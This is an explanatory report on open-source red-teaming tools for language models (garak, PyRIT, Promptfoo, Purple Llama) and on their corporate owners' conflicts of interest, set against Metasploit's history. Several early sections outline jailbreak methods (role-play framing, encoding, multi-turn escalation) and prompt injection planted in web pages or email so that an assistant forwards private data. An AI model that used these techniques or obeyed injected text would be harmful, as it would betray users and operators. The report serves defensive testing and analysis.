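# Attack tools for language models, and the companies that both maintain them and sell what they test

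## The tools and who maintains them

An attack tool for language models is software that sends hostile inputs to a model, or to an application that contains one, and reports which inputs made it fail. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents run on such models. Agents are programs that read mail, search files or place orders for a user. Companies attack their own models, as they do their own networks, to find weaknesses before outsiders do. Practitioners call this red teaming, after the side that plays the enemy in a military exercise.

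Much of the software for attacking language models is free and open-source, so anyone may read, run and change the code. Large companies back several of the best-known projects. NVIDIA, whose chips many models run on, maintains garak. Microsoft maintains PyRIT, Meta started Purple Llama, and OpenAI took over Promptfoo in 2026. All of these companies also sell models or a platform for running them, so each oversees a tool that testers can use to attack its own products. By contrast, Metasploit, the best-known attack framework in ordinary computer security, belongs to Rapid7, which sells security products but not the systems that Metasploit attacks.

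### From exploits to prompts

Metasploit is a library of working exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw in a particular program. The flaw usually has a number in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities. The tester picks an exploit, enters the target machine's address and chooses a payload, the code that the exploit will run on the target. If the target still has the flaw, the payload runs and typically gives the tester a command line on that machine. If the owner has installed the fix, the attempt fails. Some exploits are unreliable and crash their targets, but testers rarely disagree about whether an attack worked.

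Like other security testing tools, attack tools for language models have a stock of attacks, a target and a report, but each attack is a piece of text. The text might ask for something the model's maker wants it to refuse, and present the request as a scene in a play, encode it so that a simple filter misses it, or work up to it in small steps over a long conversation. A successful attack usually can't be traced to a single line of faulty code, so there is usually no patch that fixes the weakness permanently. Within a tool, a probe sends one kind of attack, and a detector checks the reply to determine whether the attack succeeded, though it can be wrong.

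When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, it described how its red team had found attacking generative systems different from attacking conventional software. The same attack on conventional software gives much the same result every time, while a generative system can answer one input in many ways, so a single refusal proves little. Testing tools therefore repeat their prompts. By default, the late 2024 version of garak collected ten replies to each prompt and reported how many looked acceptable. Microsoft's team also found that it had to look for unfair or ungrounded answers in the same exercise as security failures. The company files these under "responsible AI", and Metasploit has no equivalent for them.

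People often confuse two terms that recur across these projects, jailbreak and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its maker has trained or instructed it to refuse, as when a user talks a chatbot into writing malware. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The attacker doesn't need to use the chatbot directly and can instead plant the text in a web page or email for an assistant to read. If the assistant then forwards private messages, the victim is the person it was working for.

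Meta itself confused prompt injection with jailbreaking at first. *Announcing Purple Llama*, a note on the project's launch by the programmer Simon Willison, pointed out that the accompanying guide mentioned prompt injection only once and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions, which is a jailbreak. Meta later separated the two in Purple Llama's README, the project's introductory document. A March 2025 copy held by ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, associates prompt injection with untrusted data from third parties and jailbreaks with instructions that override a model's safety features. Usage still varies between projects. For example, garak's list of probes includes "prompt injection through text encoding", where the tester sends the disguised request directly to the model, with no third party involved.

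A guardrail is a filter around a model that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs. It is separate from the refusals the maker trained into the model, and an operator can add, replace or omit it. Testing the model alone can therefore give different results from testing the finished application.

A tool's maintainer is the person or organisation that decides which attacks the official version includes, which detectors it applies and what its default settings are. Open-source licences let anyone copy and alter a tool, but most users install the official version. The companies in this report have three roles. A security vendor, such as Rapid7, sells security products or services but not the systems under test. A platform vendor, such as NVIDIA or Microsoft, sells the cloud service, chips or software on which models run. A model vendor, such as OpenAI or Meta, builds language models and releases or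 sells them. The last two roles overlap a good deal. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistants as well as cloud computing, and OpenAI has a platform, Frontier, on which businesses build agents.

### garak

garak is a scanner. A user names a model, and garak by default runs every probe it has against it, with the detectors that each probe's developers recommend. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's README, compares it to nmap, a program that network administrators use to find out which doors on a machine stand open. The probes cover jailbreaks and prompt injection but also false claims, toxic language, leaks of training data and code that calls on software packages that do not exist. The code moved to NVIDIA's GitHub account after the project had begun, and the README still names Leon Derczynski, first author of the paper on garak, as copyright holder and contact. According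 to NVIDIA's *garak* home page, the company will go on backing the project.

The intended user does not have to be a specialist. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial written for the software company Red Hat, describes a team that has built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. The security staff ask whether anyone has tested it for jailbreaks, and the team wants to run the test on hardware it already owns.

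Such a scan differs from a search for outdated software because a newer model can be more vulnerable than an older one. In the README, NVIDIA's developers compare the results of the encoding probes on two OpenAI models. The older one, a small version of GPT-3, was vulnerable to just two of the encodings, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. This is probably because a model has to decode a disguised request before it can comply with it, and the newer model was better at decoding.

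### PyRIT

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is more a kit of parts for professional red teams than a scanner. Microsoft began building up its AI red teaming in 2019 and in 2021 released Counterfit, which automated attacks on classical machine-learning systems. Counterfit did not suit generative models, so when the red team began testing them in 2022, it wrote one-off scripts for each job and added features as needed. Microsoft published the result as PyRIT in February 2024 and credited earlier work, including garak.

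The user gives PyRIT a goal and a first set of hostile prompts. PyRIT can use a language model to write more prompts. It sends the prompts to the target, scores the replies and records the exchange. In a multi-turn attack, it also uses the score to choose what to send next, until it reaches the goal or the tester stops it. Microsoft's best evidence for the tool's value is an exercise on one of its own Copilot systems. Microsoft says the team picked one category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. In the announcement, Microsoft did not report how often the scores were right, and it warned that PyRIT does not replace manual testing.

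By Microsoft's count, the red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by late 2024, including some against Copilots. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes a service in Azure AI Foundry, the company's cloud platform for building AI applications, that uses PyRIT's attack strategies to scan customers' models and applications. The current open-source version also has a graphical interface for manual attacks, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT* project site.

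### Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a tool for developers. Programmers use its command-line program and code library to check whether their prompts and models give the answers they want, and it adds red teaming to these quality tests. Many run it as part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that start whenever someone changes a program's code. They usually test a whole application, including its instructions and data sources, though Promptfoo's README also advertises side-by-side comparison of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

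OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March and said that automated red teaming would be built into Frontier. It also promised to continue the open-source project. According to the README, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and is still under the permissive MIT licence.

### Purple Llama and CyberSecEval

Unlike the other three, Purple Llama contains defences as well as attacks. The name comes from security jargon, where a red team attacks, a blue team defends and a purple team does both. The project grew out of Meta's decision to give its Llama models away. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter what goes in and out, but once developers download a model, the filtering is up to them. Meta had recommended such filters in its guide for Llama 2. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), published that December, introduced one called Llama Guard, a model that classifies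 inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Meta released a set of security tests, CyberSecEval, at the same time, and linked the tests to voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House that year.

Meta's CyberSecEval is only partly an attack tool. Some of its tests send a model hostile input, while others measure how useful the model would be to an attacker or a defender. The first version measured how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with a cyberattack. Meta ran it on its own Llama 2 and Code Llama models and on OpenAI's GPT models, and found that the more advanced models tended to suggest more insecure code. The second version added prompt injection and attempts to make a model misuse a code interpreter, the sandbox in which some models run programs. It also counted false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous,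 because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The third version added tests of spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and of autonomous attacks. According to Meta's *Llama Protections* page, the fourth turns to defence, testing whether a model can repair vulnerable code or help analysts reason about an incident.

### Licences, releases and targets

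Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products and gives the release dates below for garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, taken from the projects' GitHub repositories on 9 November 2026. Purple Llama is not in the comparison. Its entry comes from ecosyste.ms and is much older.

| Tool | Maintainer | Licence | Latest release | The maintainer's own products that it can test |
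|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | v0.17.1, 16 October 2026 | Models on NVIDIA's NIM endpoints; NeMo Guardrails |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | v1.1.0, 4 September 2026 | Models on Azure; Copilot systems |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 | OpenAI's models; agents on Frontier, under the plan of March 2026 |
| Purple Llama, with CyberSecEval | Meta | MIT for the tests; Llama community licences for most guardrails | No numbered releases as of March 2025 | Llama models |

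NIM is NVIDIA's service for running models, and NeMo Guardrails is its software for building guardrails. Garak's developers added NeMo Guardrails as a target, according to release notes that Safety CLI reproduces. NVIDIA also packages garak for NeMo Evaluator, its software for testing models.

Each tool can test products other than its maintainer's. Microsoft lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among PyRIT's targets, and garak can connect to OpenAI, Cohere and almost any other service that returns text over the web. Universities and governments also maintain open-source tools in the field. The index includes AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, and Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute.

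### Whether Meta still maintains Purple Llama

Meta no longer depends on giving models away. In 2026 it launched the Muse family and opened the Meta Model API. The DeepLearning.AI article *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the API as the company's first paid access to its models. A safety project that Meta built around free Llama downloads could easily lose its staff in such a change, but the dated evidence doesn't show whether that has happened.

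When ecosyste.ms recorded Meta's PurpleLlama repository, Meta had last updated it on 14 February 2025 and had not archived it, which is the usual way to mark a project as finished. The README in that record stops at CyberSecEval 3, so the fourth version came later. Another catalogue entry, SourcePulse's *PurpleLlama by meta-llama*, lists the latest change as "1 week ago". That entry is undated, but it cannot be from 2026, because it gives the project's age as one year and Meta created the repository in December 2023.

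There are only indirect signs of whether Meta still maintained the older project in 2026. After the launch of Muse Spark, Meta's developer site still listed Llama Protections under "Safety", and its documentation still included *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a guardrail against jailbreaks and prompt injection. But a company can leave pages like these online long after it has stopped work on the code. Cyrus Nikolaidis, a technical lead at Meta who counts CyberSecEval and Llama Guard among his team's open-source work, writes that he worked on monitoring for the Muse Spark launch in April 2026. Some of the expertise has therefore moved to Muse Spark, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the older project.

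Inspect Evals includes a version of Meta's *CyberSecEval 4* adapted for the British institute's Inspect software. The adaptation's developers have left out two parts, on autonomous uplift and automatic patching, until they have sounder implementations. It is unclear whether Meta still actively maintains Purple Llama. No change to the repository dated 2026 has been found, nor has any announcement that Meta has stopped.

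## How Metasploit, garak and Promptfoo came under company ownership

Microsoft and Meta developed PyRIT and Purple Llama themselves, but Metasploit, garak and Promptfoo each began with one programmer and later came under company ownership. Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009, so there are 17 years of evidence on how it kept its promises. OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo only in March 2026. There is no sign that garak was sold. Its founder works for NVIDIA, and the code moved to NVIDIA's account.

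### Metasploit before the sale

H. D. Moore started Metasploit in 2003, while working on the penetration testing team of a small security consultancy, which broke into clients' systems with permission to find weak spots. As Moore tells it in *Metasploit and Money* (2010), his managers said there was no time to build a proper tool, so he wrote one in his spare time. He made it a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were weapons. Version 1.0 had 11 exploits, and most people who responded thought it was a terrible idea or badly written. One of the rudest critics, a programmer known as spoonm, became the second developer. Matt Miller joined them after version 2.0 came out in April 2004.

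Metasploit's developers changed its licence twice before any outside company owned the code. They had released the first two versions under open-source licences that let companies reuse the code freely. Then they noticed that a security company was selling an exploit tool with almost the same list of exploits as theirs, and that it had never sent them even a bug fix. Another vendor was selling laptops with Metasploit installed, just to show that its own product could detect it.

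For version 3.0, when Metasploit was still a volunteer project, the developers set up a company, Metasploit LLC, to hold their copyrights. They spent about $3,000 on legal work and fees and adopted the most restrictive licence Metasploit has had, which kept the tool free of charge but limited what other companies could do with it. In early 2008 both of Moore's partners left, and he needed new developers. He put the whole program under the BSD licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Contributors could then be sure of keeping their own work if he changed the licence again. In *Metasploit 3.2 BSD Licensing* (2008), written a year before the sale and now on Rapid7's blog, Moore predicted that the new licence would lead to commercial abuse but thought the project was strong enough to survive it.

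### The sale to Rapid7

Rapid7 sold a scanner called NeXpose, which searches networks for known vulnerabilities. In spring 2009 it approached Moore about linking NeXpose with Metasploit, because a working exploit shows that an attacker could really use a vulnerability the scanner has found. Their first trial took the wrong approach, but the talks continued and Rapid7 offered to buy the whole project. It announced the purchase on 21 October 2009. According to Dark Reading's *Metasploit Project Sold To Rapid7* (2009), the companies did not disclose the price.

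Asked on the project's mailing list what it could mean to "acquire" an open-source project, Moore (2009) explained that Rapid7 had bought his own assets and those of Metasploit LLC, including all rights to the code up to version 3.2, some rights to later code, the trademarks, the web domains and the training materials. Anyone could already use the code under the BSD licence, but a competitor could not simply have taken the Metasploit name, or the services of Moore and the developers who joined Rapid7 to work on the project full-time.

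Many of the fears came from what had happened to Nessus, a popular vulnerability scanner that was open source until its owner, Tenable, closed the code in 2005. By 2009 businesses had to pay a subscription to use it. On the day of the announcement, a contributor, Tom Van de Wiele, wrote to the mailing list that he hoped the licence would not change and that users would not have to pay for "the cool stuff" in a few years, as with Nessus. He also worried about a fork, a separately maintained copy that would split the community, and was uneasy about sending his work to a private company.

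Li (2009), a product manager at Rapid7, answered that any company could already have taken code under the BSD licence and given nothing back, whereas Rapid7 was contributing. This is true, but it does not address the worry about paying, because the same licence also lets the owner keep its later improvements private.

In an interview for *Does Metasploit Have a Future?* (Rubens, 2009), Corey Thomas, then Rapid7's vice president of products and operations, said Rapid7 would keep Metasploit open source and share the exploits its own researchers wrote, though it might charge for support. He thought Tenable had failed because it took from its community and contributed nothing.

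In *Metasploit Rising* (2009), Rapid7's announcement to users, Moore wrote that the company had committed to keeping the project open source, with "no plans" to change the licence or the way the community developed it. He went further in interviews. He told Gray, in *H D Moore sells Metasploit*, that nothing people were using would go away and that all the core software the new full-time team wrote would be free and open source. He told Dark Reading that if the project went commercial, his goal was for all the features to go into the open-source version as well.

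### Metasploit under Rapid7

Moore's goal of putting every feature into the open-source version lasted about six months. In April 2010 Rapid7 unveiled Metasploit Express, a commercial edition. Moore described it to Dark Reading, in *Rapid 7 Rolls Out First Commercial Metasploit Product* (2010), as more mainstream and affordable than other companies' commercial products. Rapid7 (2010) described three components: the unmodified framework, a workflow manager that automated the work, and a graphical interface. Datamation noted that Express was "open core" rather than open source, meaning that it wrapped proprietary components around an open-source program. Rapid7 said the framework's licence and development model would stay the same, and they did. But paying customers got the most convenient way to use the framework, which is close to what Van de Wiele had feared.

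A more advanced commercial edition, Metasploit Pro, followed. In 2011 Rapid7 also released a free Community edition, which combined the framework with the easy interface and some basic features from Pro, according to SecurityWeek's *Rapid7 Launches Community Edition of Metasploit Pro*. Rapid7 later withdrew both cheaper editions. Its *Announcement End of Life for Metasploit Express Edition* (2018) said that Express would end in June 2019 so that the company could concentrate on Pro. In July 2019 Rapid7 withdrew Community with immediate effect. Rapid7 (2019) explained that Community had once been one of the only ways to get Metasploit as a ready-made package, but that users could now get the framework through several Linux distributions or Rapid7's own installer. Those packages replaced Community as a way to install the framework, but not as a free version of the commercial interface. Neither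 edition existed in 2009, so withdrawing them did not break a promise made that year.

The Metasploit framework is still free. Rapid7 describes it as open source under a BSD-style licence in a 2026 README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Metasploit Framework*. The company offers it on its Metasploit site alongside the commercial Pro edition.

Van de Wiele had also warned against scaring away contributors. Moore reported a few months after the sale that a couple of them were unhappy to see a corporation run the project, and that many of the existing developers had taken a more passive role. But casual users had started sending in code and bug reports because they thought the project's future looked safer, so the total number of contributors rose. Rapid7 (2014) counted about 150 contributors in 2014, compared with 17 in 2009, the year of the purchase.

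The comparison probably makes Rapid7 look better than it should, because the figure of 17 counts only people who committed code to the repository, and in the early years core developers often rewrote outsiders' modules and committed the result themselves. Still, contributors plainly did not abandon the project. The Rapid7 employee who wrote the 2014 post had joined to work on the commercial side, and he admitted that he too had expected the open-source project to dry up.

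In a post that Rapid7 (2010) published nine months after the sale, Moore admitted he had agreed to it with "a small leap of faith". He served as chief security officer and later as chief research officer. According to SecurityWeek, he left in January 2016 to help build a venture capital firm and said he would keep working on Metasploit. In an interview for the tenth anniversary of the sale, he answered "Sure, yeah" when Rapid7 (2019) asked whether he was pleased with how things had gone.

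Thomas became chief executive and still held the post in May, when Rapid7 (2026) reported annual recurring revenue of $832 million. Wael Mohamed had succeeded him by August, according to Insider Monkey's *Rapid7 (RPD) Bets On A Sharper Focus To Reverse Its Slide*. The licence has stayed open beyond the tenure of both men who vouched for it in 2009.

### garak

Leon Derczynski, a professor of natural language processing at ITU Copenhagen, started garak in spring 2023. Ecosyste.ms dates the GitHub repository to 10 May of that year. According to Wikipedia, garak was first released in June 2023 under the GNU General Public License (GPL) and later changed to the Apache 2.0 licence. The date of that change is uncertain because the Wikipedia article carries a notice about a contributor close to the subject, and the repository record lists only Apache 2.0.

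The change matters because anyone who distributes a modified GPL program has to publish its source code under the same terms. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, so a company can build garak into a closed product. NVIDIA says on the project's home page that many companies have built successful products on garak.

The repository's earlier name, which ecosyste.ms also records, was leondz/garak, after Derczynski's GitHub account. Derczynski and Erick Galinkin, both NVIDIA researchers, demonstrated the tool in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and the listing for their session still linked to the old address. (Galinkin had previously led the AI research team at Rapid7.) By May 2025 the repository belonged to NVIDIA, so it most likely moved between those two dates, when Derczynski was already working for the company. The link in the listing is not conclusive, because GitHub redirects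 old repository addresses to new ones.

NVIDIA is not known to have given assurances about garak like those Rapid7 gave about Metasploit in 2009. As far as is known, NVIDIA bought nothing, so it had no deal to announce and no worried customers to reassure. Its commitments are general ones. On the project's own pages, it calls garak a free tool and invites requests for new functions. The licence is the main protection for users.

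Derczynski still runs garak. According to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*, he heads it together with the NeMo Guardrails team, who make one of the products that garak can test. The project depends heavily on one person. In May 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded 1,287 commits (saved changes to the code) by 28 contributors, and its measure of how widely the work is spread implies that one of them, presumably Derczynski, had made about 74% of the commits. If he left, NVIDIA would keep the repository but would have to find another leader or let the project decline.

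### Promptfoo

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while he led the language-model engineering team at Discord, the chat service. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he found that existing security scanners could not handle prompt injection or a chatbot that made customers unauthorized promises. In 2024 he and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool. They raised about $23.4 million, mostly in rounds led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Insight Partners. By contrast, Moore had worked on Metasploit in the evenings and paid a few thousand dollars in legal fees. Venture investors usually need a sale or a stock-market listing to get their money back, so a change of ownership was likely.

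OpenAI acquired Promptfoo soon after the 2025 funding round and did not disclose the price. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* cites the data company PitchBook's valuation of $119 million after that round. Promptfoo had 23 employees when it was acquired. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo claimed that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool and that teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it.

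OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project. The Next Web reported that it also pledged on X that Promptfoo would remain open source under its current licence and that existing customers would keep their support. Webster and D'Angelo added that the open-source suite would still work with any AI model and would support "a diverse range of providers and models". That promise, which OpenAI's announcement does not include, mattered most to people who used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's. Nobody had asked Rapid7 for a similar promise, since Rapid7 did not make the systems that Metasploit attacked.

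Promptfoo has kept its MIT licence, which is about as permissive as BSD. Releases have continued, and when Agent Security Index checked on 9 November 2026, it recorded a change to the code that same day. The README still advertises comparisons with rival models. Support for rivals could get worse without clearly breaking a promise, for example if the developers took months to add a competitor's new model. There is no evidence that this has happened.

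According to Agent Security Index, Promptfoo's open-source Community edition is free up to 10,000 probes a month, where a probe seems to mean a single test message. That is plenty for occasional checks, but a team that sent 500 hostile messages at every code change would use up the allowance in 20 runs. It is unclear whether Promptfoo introduced the limit before or after the purchase, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI.

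A monthly allowance is also a sign that some of the work, such as writing the attacks, passes through the company's servers, since there would be little reason to count usage of a program that ran entirely on the user's computer. If so, the MIT licence covers only part of the tool. Anyone could copy the code, but a fork would have to replace whatever the servers do.

There is little evidence that OpenAI has carried out its plan to build Promptfoo into Frontier. *Red teaming*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, recommends Promptfoo to those who want an open-source tool and offers enterprise customers a managed service, OpenAI Red Teaming. The page doesn't mention Frontier or specify whether the managed service runs on Promptfoo's code.

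The managed service also has conditions that the MIT licence does not. Customers may submit only code or other assets that they own or have permission to test, and they need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to analyse or report vulnerabilities in third-party or open-source code. Services of this kind normally prohibit unauthorised testing, but here OpenAI decides on the exceptions.

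Webster and D'Angelo joined OpenAI with their team and promised to keep maintaining the open-source suite. OpenAI's announcement did not make clear who would decide what goes into the suite.

### How far the licences protect users

| | Metasploit | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | H. D. Moore, 2003 | Leon Derczynski, 2023 | Ian Webster; company founded with Michael D'Angelo, 2024 |
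| Owner now | Rapid7, a security vendor | NVIDIA, a platform vendor | OpenAI, a model vendor |
| Change of ownership | Sale of the project's assets, October 2009 | Move to NVIDIA's GitHub account, probably between August 2024 and May 2025 | Sale of the company, announced March 2026 |
| Promises | Open source, no plans to change the licence, full-time developers | None known from the time of the move | Open source, same licence, support for other companies' models |
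| Licence | BSD before and since | Apache 2.0; first GPL, according to Wikipedia | MIT before and since |
| Free version | The framework; a Community edition with a graphical interface from 2011 to 2019 | The whole tool | Up to 10,000 probes a month |
| Founder's role | Senior executive at Rapid7 until 2016 | Leads the project as an NVIDIA employee | Joined OpenAI with his team |

All three tools have permissive licences today. An owner can't take back versions it has already released under an open licence, but it can release the next version under a different one, as Tenable did with Nessus, or sell new features separately, as Rapid7 did with Express. Users who object can start a fork, but they need enough volunteers to keep up with the original, and a new name, because the owner usually holds the trademark. Moore thought that a project differed from others with the same source code only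 in its recognisable brand, its community and its developers' knowledge of the code. A company that buys a project gets the brand and usually hires the developers who know the code.

Rapid7 also had a commercial reason to keep its promise. In a 2014 post, it called closing the code "product suicide", because Metasploit depends on a constant supply of exploits from outside researchers. Each exploit needs someone who understands a particular flaw in a particular program, and no single company employs enough such people. This reason is probably weaker for NVIDIA and OpenAI. Many attacks on language models are ordinary text, and another language model can write thousands of variations on them. One person also seems to have done most of the work on garak. Promptfoo has had more outside help, with over 248 contributors at the time of the sale, but OpenAI could probably keep it going without them.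 Metasploit has stayed open under Rapid7 for 17 years, but NVIDIA and OpenAI seem to need volunteers less than Rapid7 did.

### The purchases of security start-ups

Companies that sell AI red teaming but not models or a platform for running them are also being bought. Agent Security Index lists six commercial platforms, three of which have recently been sold or have agreed to a sale. Zscaler, a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025. In August 2026 Anaconda, which distributes software for Python programmers, announced that it would buy Enkrypt AI.

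On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike, one of the largest security vendors, signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode. Dreadnode, founded in 2023, runs more than 100 known attack strategies against models and agents. The price was about $95 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026), which took the figure from The Wall Street Journal. CrowdStrike has not confirmed the price. It expects to complete the deal by the end of January 2027.

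Zscaler and CrowdStrike resemble Rapid7 more than OpenAI, because their main business is security, not selling language models. But both sell defences. CrowdStrike (2026) plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into policy recommendations for Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting agents while they run, so it will sell remedies for weaknesses it finds. It will also use Dreadnode's test data to improve its SafeMind models.

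Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan, the other three platforms in the index, still have no parent company. Other independent platforms may exist outside the index, and people who leave the large companies may found new ones. Tencent, which sells cloud services and builds language models, makes A.I.G, one of the open-source tools in the index.

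## What independence and neutrality mean, and what each maintainer stands to gain

People who worry about a company owning an attack tool often ask whether the tool is still independent, but they may mean several things by that. Independence means that the tester has no stake in the result. Neutrality means testing every product with the same attacks, number of attempts, detector and settings, whoever made it. Openness means that anyone can read and change the tool's code.

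Independence, neutrality and openness can each exist without the others. Suppose a university group that sells nothing tries ten disguises on one company's model but, to save money, only two on a more expensive model, and keeps its test program private. The group is independent, but its test is neither neutral nor open.

A model vendor might send the same thousand prompts to its own model and to four competitors' models, score all the replies with the same detector and publish every result. If it kept the prompts secret so that nobody could train a model on them, the test would be neutral but not open, and the vendor would still have a stake in the results.

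An open tool can also be biased. A cloud company could publish all the code of a tool whose attacks mostly exploit quirks of a competitor's chatbot. Anyone who read the code would notice, and could add attacks on the company's own chatbot to a private copy, but the official version would still be biased and the company would still profit from the results.

Outsiders can check whether a tool is open by looking at its licence and code. If it is open, they can check much of its neutrality by reading the attacks and default settings. The code doesn't show whether the maintainer is independent, so they also need to know what it sells, who pays it and which companies it has invested in.

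Neutrality is hard to achieve even with good intentions, because the products under test behave differently. In the paper on garak, NVIDIA's researchers and their co-authors used a small language model to provoke seven other models into toxic replies. The rates ranged from 1% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for Meta's OPT. The researchers also tried Cohere's service, but it rejected toxic prompts, so they could not get full results and Cohere has no score in the comparison.

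NVIDIA has no score either, since other organisations had made all seven models. The researchers probably just picked models that their readers knew. Still, NVIDIA employed three of the five authors, and the comparison does include a score for GPT-4 (2.9%).

### A view from outside the home team

The garak paper also draws on an idea that is easy to confuse with independence. It quotes the British Ministry of Defence's view, from a 2021 handbook on red teaming, that a red team provides "an external viewpoint separate to that of 'home team' decision-makers". The home team are the people who made the plan and share its assumptions. The red team questions those assumptions, looks for flaws in the reasoning and suggests alternatives.

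A military red team is not independent in the sense used here. Its members serve the same ministry as the planners and want the same side to win, but they are useful because they did not write the plan. A company's internal red team can offer the same kind of outside view, as Microsoft's does when it attacks Copilot, although the company pays both the red team and the people who built the product.

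The garak researchers claim that their tool can supply this outside view by mapping where a model is weak. That is plausible when a bank scans its own chatbot, because the people who wrote the attacks never saw the bank's plans and don't share its staff's ideas about what customers will type. It is less clear when NVIDIA uses garak on Nemotron, its own family of language models, because the developers of the tool and the model work for the same company, though separate teams can still surprise each other.

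A tool's independence also depends on who uses it and what they test. Microsoft has little at stake when a hospital uses PyRIT to test an assistant that runs on the hospital's own computers, but a great deal when a journalist uses it to test Copilot.

### Which errors would pay

Most attack tools for language models report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the detector marks as successful, so a higher score is worse for the product. The score is too low if the attacks are weak or out of date, or if the detector misses harmful replies. It is too high if the detector counts harmless replies as successful attacks.

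A maintainer could profit from low scores for its own products or high scores for a competitor's. If it sells a remedy, such as a guardrail or a testing service, it could also profit from high scores for all products. These interests can conflict, since a company that sells both models and filters would like models in general to look risky but its own to look safe.

Companies also have an interest in accurate scores. If a company's tool misses a weakness before release, an outsider may find it afterwards, when it costs more to fix. This interest is strongest while the scores stay inside the company. Once a score appears in an advertisement or an audit, the company benefits from a low score even if it is inaccurate.

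The table shows which errors would benefit each maintainer. A motive to make an error is not evidence that anyone has acted on it.

| Maintainer and tool | Low scores would pay for | High scores would pay for | Remedy it sells or publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, Metasploit | Its own security products | Almost any target | Vulnerability scanning, Metasploit Pro |
| NVIDIA, garak | Nemotron models; models behind NeMo Guardrails | Models that run on competitors' chips; models without a guardrail | NeMo Guardrails |
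| Microsoft, PyRIT | Copilot; models on Azure | Models hosted elsewhere; models without a filter | Azure AI Content Safety; paid scans |
| Meta, Purple Llama | Llama and Muse models | Other companies' models | Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, free of charge |
| OpenAI, Promptfoo | OpenAI's models; finished agents on Frontier | Other companies' models; customers' applications before they buy help | OpenAI Red Teaming; testing planned for Frontier |

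### Rapid7

Rapid7 sells vulnerability scanning and the commercial edition of Metasploit, so it gains when customers believe their networks have many vulnerabilities. It does not sell the operating systems, databases or web servers that Metasploit attacks, and it gains nothing if one of them looks safer than another. The small exceptions are Rapid7's own products, which could also have flaws, and competitors' security products, which are possible targets. Rapid7 could in principle profit from false alarms, but testers would usually notice them.

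### NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes nearly all its money from the hardware on which models run. In the three months to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, about 93% (NVIDIA, 2026). A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, notes that NVIDIA has the biggest share of the AI chip market and has backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. NVIDIA therefore gains little if garak makes one customer's model look worse than another's, but it would lose a great deal if bad scores put businesses off language models altogether.

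Google is a partial exception because it designs its own processors with Broadcom and also builds the Gemini models. If a bad score led a business to choose another model over Gemini, NVIDIA might sell more chips.

Low scores for Nemotron would also help NVIDIA, but the direct benefit is probably small, because NVIDIA releases its open models for download and presumably uses them mainly to increase demand for its hardware. NeMo Guardrails gives it a reason to want high scores for models that have no guardrail. Guardrails may also help its chip business, since a guardrail that uses a language model to check each message needs extra computing.

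NVIDIA could soon have another interest. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced on 3 September, as NVIDIA's chief executive, that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a website where developers share more than 3 million models. The purchase was still pending in mid-November, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026), and NVIDIA expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. (The exit in that title was short, as NVIDIA reportedly reinstated Huang on 23 November.)

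Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote on 28 October that the US Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI. According to the report NDTV carried, officials have also asked how NVIDIA might use the site to harm its competitors. Such questions are routine before a merger and may not lead to any action.

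Garak can already test models from Hugging Face directly. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will own both the tool and the site where many testers get their targets, and more than 500 of the models there will be its own. Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting open models "from every model builder" and that nobody would need NVIDIA's hardware to use it. Those are promises of openness and neutrality, but NVIDIA can't be independent while its own models compete for downloads on the site.

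NVIDIA made a similar promise after it bought SchedMD in December 2025. SchedMD's open-source software helps run supercomputers, and some specialists feared losing access to it.

Huang also listed model evaluation among the things NVIDIA could help improve at Hugging Face. NVIDIA has no known plan to show garak's scores on the site. If it did show them, they could influence which models people download, and NVIDIA would gain more from low scores for Nemotron.

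### Microsoft

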